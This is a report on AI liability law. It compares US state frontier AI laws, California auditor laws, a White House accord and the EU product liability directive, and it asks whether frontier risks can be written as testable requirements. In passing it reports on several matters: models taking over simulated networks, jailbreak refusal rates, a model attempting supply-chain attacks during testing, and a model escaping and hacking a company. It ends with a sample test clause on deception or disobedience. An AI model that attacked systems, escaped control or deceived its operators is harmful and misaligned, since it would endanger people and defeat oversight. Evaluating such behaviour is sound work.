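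The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares the three laws and describes their common template. They apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the European threshold. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. All three concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few dangers, such as weapons of mass destruction, an autonomous cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

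| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
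| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

The gas developer is too small for these laws, but they do cover the company whose general-purpose model it uses. Suppose that company's published framework promises that, before the release of each new model, outside testers will try to get it to attack a simulated gas network. The company then skips the test to release a model sooner. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek a penalty because the company "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". He has to prove only that the company made the promise and broke it.

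The company also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how well it follows its framework, such as announcing that a model passed a test the company skipped. Statements made in good faith are exempt.

Victims cannot sue under these laws. They could try to use a violation in an ordinary negligence case, but a court would probably not treat it as automatic proof of carelessness, because a single house fire is not the type of accident that a law on catastrophic risk aims to prevent. The broken promise would still be useful evidence.

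The penalties are small for companies of this size and far below the European maximum. A firm with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than an hour. Its executives might worry more about the publicity of a state lawsuit.

### What stops a firm from promising little

Like the European code of practice, the state laws specify what a framework must cover. California and Illinois each list ten topics, including risk thresholds, safeguards, pre-release review, protection against model theft, and incident response. According to the summary of existing law in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, a bill tracker's page on a later California law, a framework must also describe the developer's approach to "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". A voluntary standard can therefore bind a company that never had to adopt it. If the company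 writes in its framework that it follows a particular NIST test, it must run that test.

But the company decides what to write under each heading. It could say that it considers standards case by case, or set its risk threshold so high that no model is likely to reach it. It can also weaken the framework later, although in California it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

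Other pressures discourage companies from publishing a very thin framework. Journalists and competitors can read it, and in a negligence case a jury may hear that every other leading developer promised more. Most of these companies must also give the European Commission a framework under the code of practice, and maintaining one good document is easier than maintaining two. None of these pressures lets an attorney general penalize a company because its framework is undemanding.

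Outside audits in Illinois will be of limited help with this problem. Auditors will have to meet requirements on competence and conflicts of interest, and the results must be published, but their task is to assess compliance, so a developer that promises little should pass easily. The audits should be much better at catching a company that promises a lot and quietly does less.

Legislators considered stronger rules. New York's original bill would have prohibited the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", regardless of the developer's own policy, but amendments removed that clause. In California, Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2024, arguing that it applied strict rules to large models regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, wrote that SB 53 lost safety and liability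 provisions after lobbying by the technology industry.

Critics are right that a duty to keep one's promises is weaker than a duty to be safe. But a general ban on unreasonable risk would have raised the hard question of what is reasonable when experts disagree about the danger. Attorneys general can enforce the current laws without answering it. The laws also produce public documents that legislators could later compare when setting a minimum standard.

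Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers will offer their models in those states as well as everywhere else.

### California's shrinking shield

Some proposals go further and offer developers protection from victims' lawsuits in return for outside certification. California's SB 813 began as one. Under the 2025 version, the attorney general would have licensed private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer whose model was certified at the time of an injury would have had a rebuttable presumption that it exercised reasonable care. The law firm Pillsbury suggested at the time that certification could become a "strategic asset" that offered legal protection. The bill's history is on CalMatters' *SB 813* page.

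Supporters of this approach argue that specialised private bodies can update their tests faster than a legislature can amend a law. Developers would volunteer for outside scrutiny because they would get something valuable in return. Small companies, which cannot easily afford years of litigation, would know what they had to do.

The main objection is that developers would choose and pay the certifiers. If several bodies offered the same legal protection, a developer would have reason to pick the one with the easiest tests, and the others might relax theirs to keep clients. Injured people would have no say in this, although the certificate would count against them in court.

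The version that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 omits the presumption. It provides that, when somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Courts already treat standards in much the same way, but the provision makes it harder for a judge to exclude the audit as irrelevant. That could help either side, since an audit may also record a weakness that the developer then ignored.

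The law now sets up a voluntary scheme for recognising auditors. By 2028 a state agency must set criteria for "independent verification organizations" that assess the risks of AI systems. It must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The organisations may charge market rates, but their fee cannot depend on the result. This removes one direct incentive for a favourable assessment, although auditors who want repeat business still have a reason to be lenient. Developers do not have to hire these organisations, and failing to meet a standard under the law does not by itself create liability.

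A companion law, AB 1405, is stricter about who may audit. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that the law requires a state registry by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the AI audits needed to comply with state law. OpenAI supported both laws.

BSA, a trade association for software companies, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing and a separate California regime could fragment the rules. It welcomed the 24 August amendments, which removed a new state commission and the power to write minimum safety standards. As amended, SB 813 mainly regulates auditors rather than AI itself.

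### Immunity for the largest disasters

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, offers developers much more. Under the bill, a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol before releasing the model. A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or through certain autonomous conduct by the model that would be a crime if a human did it.

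The bill would produce strange results. A homeowner could sue if the company's carelessness allowed its model to help cause one house fire, but families could not sue if the same carelessness allowed the model, acting on its own, to attack gas networks and kill 200 people. The liability shield also depends on what the developer did before release, so it could still apply if the developer failed to respond to later warnings, unless that failure was reckless.

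The conditions are also easy to meet. The protocol needs only a "high-level summary" of matters such as tests, thresholds and safeguards, and the developer may redact it. A developer need not publish anything new for a model if the developer does not reasonably foresee that the model will differ materially from one it has already evaluated. It can also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the European code of practice. Following the code would then help protect the company in Illinois from claims by victims of a catastrophe, even though it does not create a presumption of compliance in Europe.

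OpenAI backed the bill (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). One argument for the bill is that ordinary liability gives developers a reason for secrecy, which a shield would weaken. Another is that damages after a disaster could exceed anything the company can pay or insure, so potential liability on that scale may do little to improve its behaviour. This second argument would be stronger if the bill replaced the lost claims with, for example, compulsory insurance or a compensation fund, but it contains neither.

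Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) called the bar "very low" and did not expect the bill to pass. Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which would require a public safety plan and incident reports and make developers liable for certain harms to children. SB 3444 missed its committee deadlines, and the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Illinois enacted the audit law instead.

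### One fire under three rules

The difference between a defence and a presumption is easiest to see in an example. Suppose the gas developer followed NIST's AI framework carefully. It listed the ways its system could fail, including sensors that go dead and sensors whose readings drift upwards. It tested for dead sensors, but recorded that drift was unlikely and that it would not test for it. A sensor drifts, the pressure rises and a house burns down. The homeowner sues for negligence.

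If no statute applies, the homeowner must prove that a reasonable developer would have tested for drift and that the test would have prevented the fire. The developer shows the jury its records, which suggest that it is a serious company but also prove that it knew about drift and chose not to test for it. The NIST framework left that choice to the developer, so compliance is weak evidence that the choice was sensible. If an expert testifies that the test takes one day and that competitors run it, the homeowner will probably win.

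**A presumption of reasonable care.** Suppose the state had adopted the 2025 version of SB 813, but with the presumption based on following NIST's framework instead of holding a private certificate. Once the developer proves that it followed the framework, the jury must presume that it took reasonable care unless the homeowner proves otherwise. But the homeowner already had to prove carelessness, and the expert's evidence does that. The presumption should therefore change little in most cases, though it may make jurors more cautious and could matter when the law would otherwise let them infer carelessness from the accident itself. The European presumption of conformity helps a provider more because the provider would otherwise have to show that its system meets the legal requirements before selling it.

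**An affirmative defence.** Under a law like Ohio's, the developer must prove that its programme reasonably conformed to the framework. If it does, the homeowner loses, even after proving that the test was cheap and would have prevented the fire. The homeowner's best argument is that the developer did not conform, but that would be difficult to show because NIST's framework allows an organisation to leave a risk unmeasured if it properly documents the decision. The note about drift, the most damaging document in the case without a statute, therefore becomes part of the defence.

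In Texas the developer would be in the first of these positions, since the state's AI law does not affect the homeowner's claim.

An affirmative defence is therefore only as good as the standard it refers to. The same defence would have been much fairer under a performance standard that required a drift test, because the developer would have had to run the test to qualify.

### Federal law and the states

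Congress could displace all of these state laws by statute, and a federal agency could do so within the powers Congress has given it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, and Congress has not passed a general replacement since.

President Trump has tried other means. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told federal agencies to discourage them. An executive order directs the government's own agencies but cannot cancel a state statute. In a policy statement proposed in July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, warned that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws such as Colorado's, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*.

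A policy statement gives an agency's reading of the law, and courts may disagree with it. The theory also works poorly against SB 53 and laws modeled on it, because they require a company to publish and follow a safety framework but do not specify how its model should answer.

The state laws also let a developer comply by meeting a federal standard that the state has designated as substantially equivalent, though in California this covers only incident reports. Illinois would accept only a federal standard that requires outside audits at least as rigorous as its own. If Congress displaced the state laws without replacing them, frontier frameworks would again be ordinary promises in the United States.

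Illinois governor JB Pritzker defended his state's law by saying the federal government was "unwilling to step in", according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Newsom and OpenAI have both called for national rules. But when the White House announced its own policy in September, the vice president stressed that it preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

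### The White House Accord

That policy took the form of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document with four layers of control:

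- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including whether it enters other computer systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks that these controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each company will only "aim" to have its board committee meet by the end of January. The companies have not agreed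 on when the auditors must finish.

The accord has no legal force of its own and creates no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. A company that has no auditor on 1 January will not have broken the law for that reason alone. The accord cannot displace state law, and it is unlikely to qualify as an equivalent federal standard in Illinois because it does not set out what an auditor must examine or publish.

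The agreement by six leading developers to undergo outside audits could still acquire some legal force indirectly. If a company announces that it has hired an independent auditor when it has not, regulators could treat the announcement as deceptive under ordinary consumer law. In a negligence case, a lawyer could cite the agreement as evidence of what careful developers do, even against a company that never signed it, such as Microsoft or Amazon.

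California's SB 53 provides the most direct route. It requires a large developer's framework to describe the company's internal governance and use of outside assessors. If a company includes its commitments under the accord there, the attorney general can penalise it for breaking them. Its lawyers may therefore advise it to describe the audits in general terms or leave them out.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and the accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The minimum standards due in January will probably be the first text legislators could use. Each company is responsible for its own standards, so there may be six versions.

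## How European product liability uses safety rules

In Europe, a person injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving carelessness, whereas American victims of AI accidents usually have to prove it. EU law has provided for such claims since 1985, but it was unclear whether the 1985 directive covered software. Its 2024 replacement, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, explicitly covers software and lets claimants use breaches of safety rules to help prove a defect.

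The new directive applies to products that first reach the market on or after 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which left products launched that day under neither the old law nor the new one. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* moved the start a day earlier.

### Who can claim, and where

Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), only people can claim compensation, not companies or towns. They can claim for losses from death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, destroyed data, and damage to property that they did not use exclusively for work. If the gas system causes a fire, the homeowner can claim for burns and damage to the house, but the town cannot claim for its pipes. A rejected job applicant has no claim either because, according to the preamble, discrimination,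 privacy violations and purely financial losses do not by themselves create liability.

The preamble also states that a provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer, whether customers install the software or use it over the internet. The maker of a defective component can be liable too. If a fault in the general-purpose model caused the fire, the homeowner could sue the model company, the gas developer or both, and collect full damages from either. The directive does not cover free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

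Each member state has to turn the directive into national law by 9 December. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished by late summer. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no visible progress. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands expected to pass their laws in the autumn, so more countries have probably finished since then.

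A missed deadline matters because a victim generally cannot directly enforce a directive against a private company. Spanish courts would have to read existing Spanish law in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows. A victim who still lost out because of the delay could try to recover that loss from the state.

### What makes a product defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or the safety that EU or national law requires. The court looks at what the general public may expect and considers all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the product's ability to keep learning after its sale, any recall, and "relevant product safety requirements". If a product is meant to prevent damage, as a smoke alarm is, the court also considers any failure to do so.

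Several of these points are strict on AI developers. A warning does not make an unsafe product safe. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes.

The main difference from negligence is that the court examines the product, not the company's conduct. If the gas system is defective, it is because it relies on a dead sensor, not because the developer skipped the false-reading test. A developer with excellent procedures is still liable for that defect, so a certificate under a management-system standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 is much less useful here than before an American jury.

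### Getting the evidence

The homeowner cannot see how the gas system works internally, and many European legal systems give claimants little access to an opponent's files. Article 9 therefore lets a court order disclosure once the claimant has presented evidence "sufficient to support the plausibility of the claim". The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who attends a hearing. The developer may have to compile new documents from its records and present them in an understandable form. The developer can also request evidence from the homeowner.

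AI regulation makes this right more valuable because it requires companies to keep written records. A claimant with a plausible case could ask for the relevant parts of a provider's technical documentation or of a frontier developer's risk assessment under the code of practice.

If the defendant fails to disclose what the court ordered, the court presumes that the product is defective.

### From a broken safety rule to a presumed defect

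The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Article 10 creates several presumptions that ease this burden. The one that connects liability to safety law works as follows:

1. The claimant identifies one of the "mandatory product safety requirements laid down in Union or national law".
2. The claimant shows that this requirement was "intended to protect against the risk of the damage suffered".
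3. The claimant demonstrates that the product does not comply with it.
4. The court presumes that the product is defective.
5. The manufacturer may rebut the presumption by proving that the product was not defective after all.

This resembles negligence per se, except that the manufacturer's fault remains irrelevant. The claimant must still show that the defect caused the injury, but the court presumes this too if the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption.

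The fifth step is consistent with Article 7 if a breach of a safety rule does not always mean that the product was unsafe. Otherwise a proven breach would be enough to prove a defect, because under Article 7 a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires. The preamble gives the example of a product without the logging function that the law requires. Suppose the gas system keeps no logs, so the court presumes a defect. The developer might then use the town's own pressure records to show that, despite the breach, the system raised the alarm at once and the operator ignored it.

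Missing logs may also be the easiest breach to prove, because anyone can see that a log is empty, whereas experts have to judge whether a system is "as resilient as possible", as Article 15 of the AI Act requires.

Two other presumptions do not depend on safety rules. The court presumes a defect if the damage came from an "obvious malfunction" in ordinary use, such as a glass bottle exploding. It must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but faces "excessive difficulties" in proving them. The preamble mentions machine learning as a possible source of such difficulties, and the claimant need not explain how the AI works.

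Companies worry about how courts will apply these presumptions. The European Justice Forum, a Brussels business group, has asked the Commission for guidance on them, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive*. Concern about uneven rules has some basis, since Reed Smith found that Finland and Sweden had drafted a less demanding "excessive difficulties" test, which the directive does not clearly allow.

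### Where a voluntary standard fits

A product that fails a voluntary standard does not by that fact alone breach a mandatory requirement, so the first step of the presumption is not met. This is true even of a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal, because a manufacturer may meet the law in another way. Such standards have been part of EU law since *James Elliott*, so a claimant could argue that their clauses are requirements "laid down in Union law", but the requirements must also be mandatory. Failing a standard would meet this step if a law made that standard compulsory.

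The homeowner can still use the standard as evidence. If it requires a test with dead sensors and the gas system would have failed that test, an expert can argue that the system breaches Article 15, which is mandatory. The same failure may also show that the system lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect.

A developer that followed the standard would probably benefit from the AI Act's presumption of conformity in the damages claim too, so the homeowner would need evidence that the system broke the law despite meeting the standard. But a system that meets every legal requirement can still be defective, because the public may be entitled to expect more than those requirements.

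The developer also cannot easily use compliance with the standard as a defence. Article 11 exempts a manufacturer if it proves that the defect is "due to compliance of the product with legal requirements". According to the preamble, compliance must be precisely the reason for the defect. The exemption protects a company that the law forced to build something unsafe, whereas a developer that chose to follow a poor standard could have added the missing safeguard.

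Another exemption applies if nobody could have discovered the defect, given "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge". The test depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the company knew. A published standard that describes a fault nearly rules out this exemption for that fault. If the standard omits the fault, that helps the developer much less than a mention would hurt, since a single research paper might have described it. Countries may also restrict the exemption. Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering.

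Manufacturers can normally escape liability for defects that arose after the sale. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates within their control, as it often will with AI.

A member state could not reward compliance with a standard by giving developers an Ohio-style defence against these claims. The directive prohibits national rules that limit a developer's liability towards an injured person, and it generally bars countries from setting stricter or more lenient rules than its own.

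### Safety rules that do not apply yet

The presumption applies only if the product had to meet a requirement. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems start to apply on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as gas supply, almost a year after the new liability rules. In the meantime, the homeowner can hardly prove a breach of Article 15, because the developer does not yet have to comply with it.

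The postponement created this gap, because the requirements would otherwise have started before the directive. Late standards were one reason for the postponement, so a private committee's slow work also delayed a right that would have helped accident victims. That right may never apply to some systems, because designs first sold before the requirements start are generally exempt. A claimant injured by such a system in 2030 may have no breach to point to.

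A developer can be liable before the standards are ready. The homeowner can still demand documents, rely on an obvious malfunction or prove the defect in the ordinary way. Older safety laws also already apply. For example, a medical device that uses AI must meet the EU's rules for medical devices, and consumer products must meet the general product safety regulation, which the preamble names as a source of mandatory requirements. A lawyer could also argue that the public is entitled to expect a gas system in 2027 to have the safety that legislators had already agreed to require, although the developer would reply that legislators deliberately gave it more time.

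Late standards could also make it harder to prove a breach after December 2027. Without a standard on robustness, the homeowner's and developer's experts would each have to say what "as resilient as possible" requires, and the homeowner has the burden of proof.

### Are the duties on frontier models product safety rules?

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but it is unsettled whether those duties are "product safety requirements."

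The AI Act's obligations for models arguably count as product safety requirements. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the Act as "a product regulation that reaches the model" and notes that the Commission treats access through an online interface as placing a model on the market. The new Product Liability Directive covers software as a product, which suggests that it also covers models sold commercially. Article 55 of the AI Act also aims to protect health and safety, among other things.

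The case against presuming a defect from a breach of Article 55 is probably stronger. Article 10 of the directive concerns whether the product complies, while most of Article 55 covers what the provider does, such as evaluating the model, assessing risks and reporting incidents. Reporting an incident a week late, for example, does not make a model less safe. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) links the EU's product safety framework to the provisions on high-risk systems, and stresses that the Act treats models and systems separately. Article 55 is also about large-scale harm, so a court might decide that its protective purpose does not cover a single house fire.

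The duty to protect the model with adequate cybersecurity is the best candidate, because it concerns a property of the model and the directive expressly mentions cybersecurity. If a thief stole a badly protected model and used it to attack the gas network, the injured homeowner would have a reasonable argument. The thief's involvement would not reduce the model company's liability to the homeowner.

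The distinction between product and provider also matters for high-risk systems, because the duty to run a quality management system, the main subject of EN 18286, falls on the provider. Even after December 2027, a breach of that duty probably would not create a presumption that the gas system is defective, though it might explain how a defect got past the provider's checks.

### One fire and three sale dates

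Suppose a town in Lithuania buys the gas system. On 10 June 2028 a pressure sensor fails, the system keeps using the sensor's last reading, the pressure rises and a fire burns the homeowner. The homeowner's legal position depends on when the developer first sold the system.

| First sale | Liability rules | AI Act's high-risk requirements | Homeowner's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | 1985 directive | Do not apply | May have to argue that software is a product, without the new presumptions or right to documents |
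| 15 March 2027 | New directive | Do not apply | Can demand documents and use the presumptions that need no broken rule |
| 15 January 2028 | New directive | Apply | Can also rely on a breach of Article 15 |

In the case of the March 2027 sale, the homeowner gives the court the fire investigators' report, which shows that the system raised the pressure while a sensor was dead. The report makes the claim plausible, so the court orders the developer to disclose its test records, which show that it skipped the false-reading test.

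The homeowner first argues that this was an obvious malfunction. The developer answers that the sensor malfunctioned and the software responded correctly to the reading it had. A court could accept either view, though sensors fail often enough that a gas system should be designed to handle it. The homeowner also argues that the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove. The skipped test helps here because it makes it more likely that the fault went unnoticed. If the court presumes a defect, it will probably presume the causal link too, since fires are a typical result of excess gas pressure.

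If the sale is in January 2028, the homeowner has a more direct route. An expert feeds a dead sensor's reading to a copy of the system, which raises no alarm. If the court agrees that this breaches Article 15, it presumes that the system was defective, and the developer has to prove that it was safe enough. If the developer had followed a cited standard that covered dead sensors, the expert would first have to overcome the presumption of conformity, and the failed test would be good evidence against it.

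The homeowner has three years to sue from when they know, or should know, of the injury, the defect and the company responsible. If they learn the last of these facts from the investigators' report on 1 September 2028, the period runs to September 2031. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, which is March 2037 for the earlier of these two sales.

### The directive that the Commission withdrew

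In 2022, the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that require fault. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) explains that it would have made proof easier through disclosure and rebuttable presumptions, without making companies automatically liable for every bad outcome. If a provider ignored a disclosure order, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025). The proposal also included a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output or its failure to produce an output.

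The homeowner would have gained little from the directive, because the product liability rules already offer similar help without requiring proof of fault. The rejected job applicant and the town with the damaged pipes could have gained much more, since their losses fall outside those rules and they have to rely on national law. But to use the causal presumption against the provider of a high-risk system, they would have had to prove that the provider had broken particular duties in the AI Act. If the directive had passed in that form, the postponement of those duties would have weakened it too.

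The Commission announced in early 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*. It formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that supporters in Parliament attributed the decision to technology companies pressing for simpler rules. Both explanations may be right. The Commission was cutting regulation to make Europe more competitive, and commissioner Jozef Síkela has since cited "a big reluctance by the Council", which represents national governments. Parliament was also divided, with three political groups on its consumer protection committee rejecting the proposal. In December 2025 its legal affairs committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court, according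 to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for that committee, recommended going further than the Commission had, with strict liability for high-risk systems and a single operator responsible to the victim. Under that rule, the gas developer's compliance with a standard would hardly matter.

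The argument returned to Parliament in October 2026. Soares (2026) reported in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that Síkela said the AI Act and the new product liability rules cover certain aspects of liability. Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, correctly objected that fines punish a company without compensating its victims, and added that victims still struggle to prove fault and causation. The centre-right answered that Europe already has a full rulebook, which is only partly in force. That is a better reason to wait and see how courts use the new presumptions than to do nothing about losses the presumptions don't cover.

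The Dutch Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak wants a new liability act to cover the testing and development of AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. This would fill a gap in the new directive, under which a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A company hacked by an escaped model, as Hugging Face was, cannot claim under the directive at all. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. For breaking safety rules to count against the developer, either plan would need to settle which rules a model must meet before its release.

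## Whether frontier risks can be written as testable requirements

How well a rule on what a model must do before release works depends on its wording, and the same is true of any standard that a court consults. The European Commission's checklist is strict, requiring reproducible, verifiable tests of the product itself. No harmonised standard covers frontier models yet, so the three sample clauses below are invented. They cover hacking, biological weapons, and models that pursue aims their developers did not intend.

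### Hacking

A clause on offensive cyber capability might read:

> The provider shall switch off the model's safeguards and run it ten times on each network in Annex A, allowing at least 100 million tokens per run. If the model takes control of a network in any run, the provider shall apply the safeguards in Annex B before release.

Tokens are the short pieces of text that developers count to measure how much a model reads and writes, so the token allowance limits how long the model can keep trying.

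The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, already runs similar tests on "cyber ranges", which are simulated company networks. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI also spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both of these OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12, with a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

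Judging by these results, the sample clause works well as a testable requirement. Anyone can verify whether a model took over a network, and two laboratories testing GPT-6.2 Astra would almost certainly agree. They might have disagreed about Claude Mythos Preview if each had run it only once, because it failed seven times in ten. If a laboratory ran it ten times, the chance of seeing no successes would be about 3%.

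A failed attempt is much weaker evidence. AISI found that raising the limit on computing power changes the measured capability, so a model that fails with 100 million tokens might succeed with a billion. The results can also overstate the danger. Zero Energy had no active defenders, a setup error gave the models extra starting access, and AISI had switched off safeguards that the public versions have.

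The clause also depends on Annex B, which would have to state how well the safeguards must work. OpenAI reports that on its own set of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's refusals), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. A standard could require a 90% refusal rate, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 59% of the time. OpenAI also monitors accounts, which should catch some of these attackers, but a refusal rate does not measure that. OpenAI also chose the requests in its test, and if a standard published its own list, developers could train their models to refuse exactly those requests.

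### How quickly a cyber test wears out

In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, NIST's CAISI, jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave the results with 95% confidence intervals, so two governments can evidently agree on a test and state its uncertainty. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench by September. The benchmark therefore can no longer measure how much stronger the next model is.

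The same model scores very differently on other tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular, says the model solved 63% of the easy challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real systems, 39% of the hard ones and none of the most difficult. If a standard named only one of these tests, that choice would in effect decide how dangerous the model looked.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models can complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, its estimate was eight months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported. EN 18286, the quality management standard, took 41 months from request to citation. At the faster rate, models would complete tasks about 400 times as long after 41 months. That extrapolation is too long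 to trust, but at that rate task length would still grow almost fourfold in the last nine months of the procedure, after the public enquiry had closed. Models completed AISI's two cyber ranges within about seven months of each other. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said of the Zero Energy range that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

How much this matters depends on how the standard uses the result. An old test can still trigger safeguards, because a model that can take over The Last Ones remains dangerous no matter how many other models can too. But a regulator cannot use the test to determine whether safeguards that were adequate for Claude Mythos Preview are adequate for GPT-6.2 Astra.

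OpenAI's broader definition should age better. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level if, among other things, it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". AISI agreed that its results supported this rating for both Astra models. But the definition would probably fail the Commission's check because the developer decides how many systems are "many" and which ones count as hardened.

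### Help with biological weapons

Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps people make a biological weapon by letting them try. A clause would have to use harmless laboratory tasks instead:

> The provider shall compare novices who use the model with novices who use only the internet on the tasks in Annex C. If the first group succeeds more than twice as often, the provider shall apply the safeguards in Annex D before release.

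Researchers have already used this design, which comes from medical trials. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices. About 5% of those with AI models completed the core tasks, against about 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across the individual tasks, the best estimate was that the models made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. These results are too uncertain to show whether the models passed or failed the sample clause.

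A larger trial would help, but reliably detecting a doubling from 7% would take roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part. Time is as much of a problem as money. The trial ran in the summer of 2025, and developers had released stronger models by the time the results appeared in 2026. A provider that waited for such a trial before every release would fall far behind its competitors, and one that tested only every third model would be guessing about the other two.

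Written questions are cheaper and give the same score every time, but they measure whether the model answers correctly, not whether a novice can act on the answers, which the trial was meant to measure. Experts also disagree about how well success at harmless tasks predicts success at dangerous ones. The figure of two in the clause would therefore be a policy choice that the trial could not show to be right.

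Testing the model as released may not be enough either. In October 2026 AISI assessed a safeguard that removes dangerous material from the training data of openly available biological models. The safeguard worked, but not necessarily against users who trained the model further. A model could therefore pass the test at release and fail it after a user alters it.

### Aims the developer did not intend

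A clause on this risk, known as misalignment, could concern what the model does:

> In 3,000 simulated tasks in which the model could do better by deceiving or disobeying its operator, it shall not do so once.

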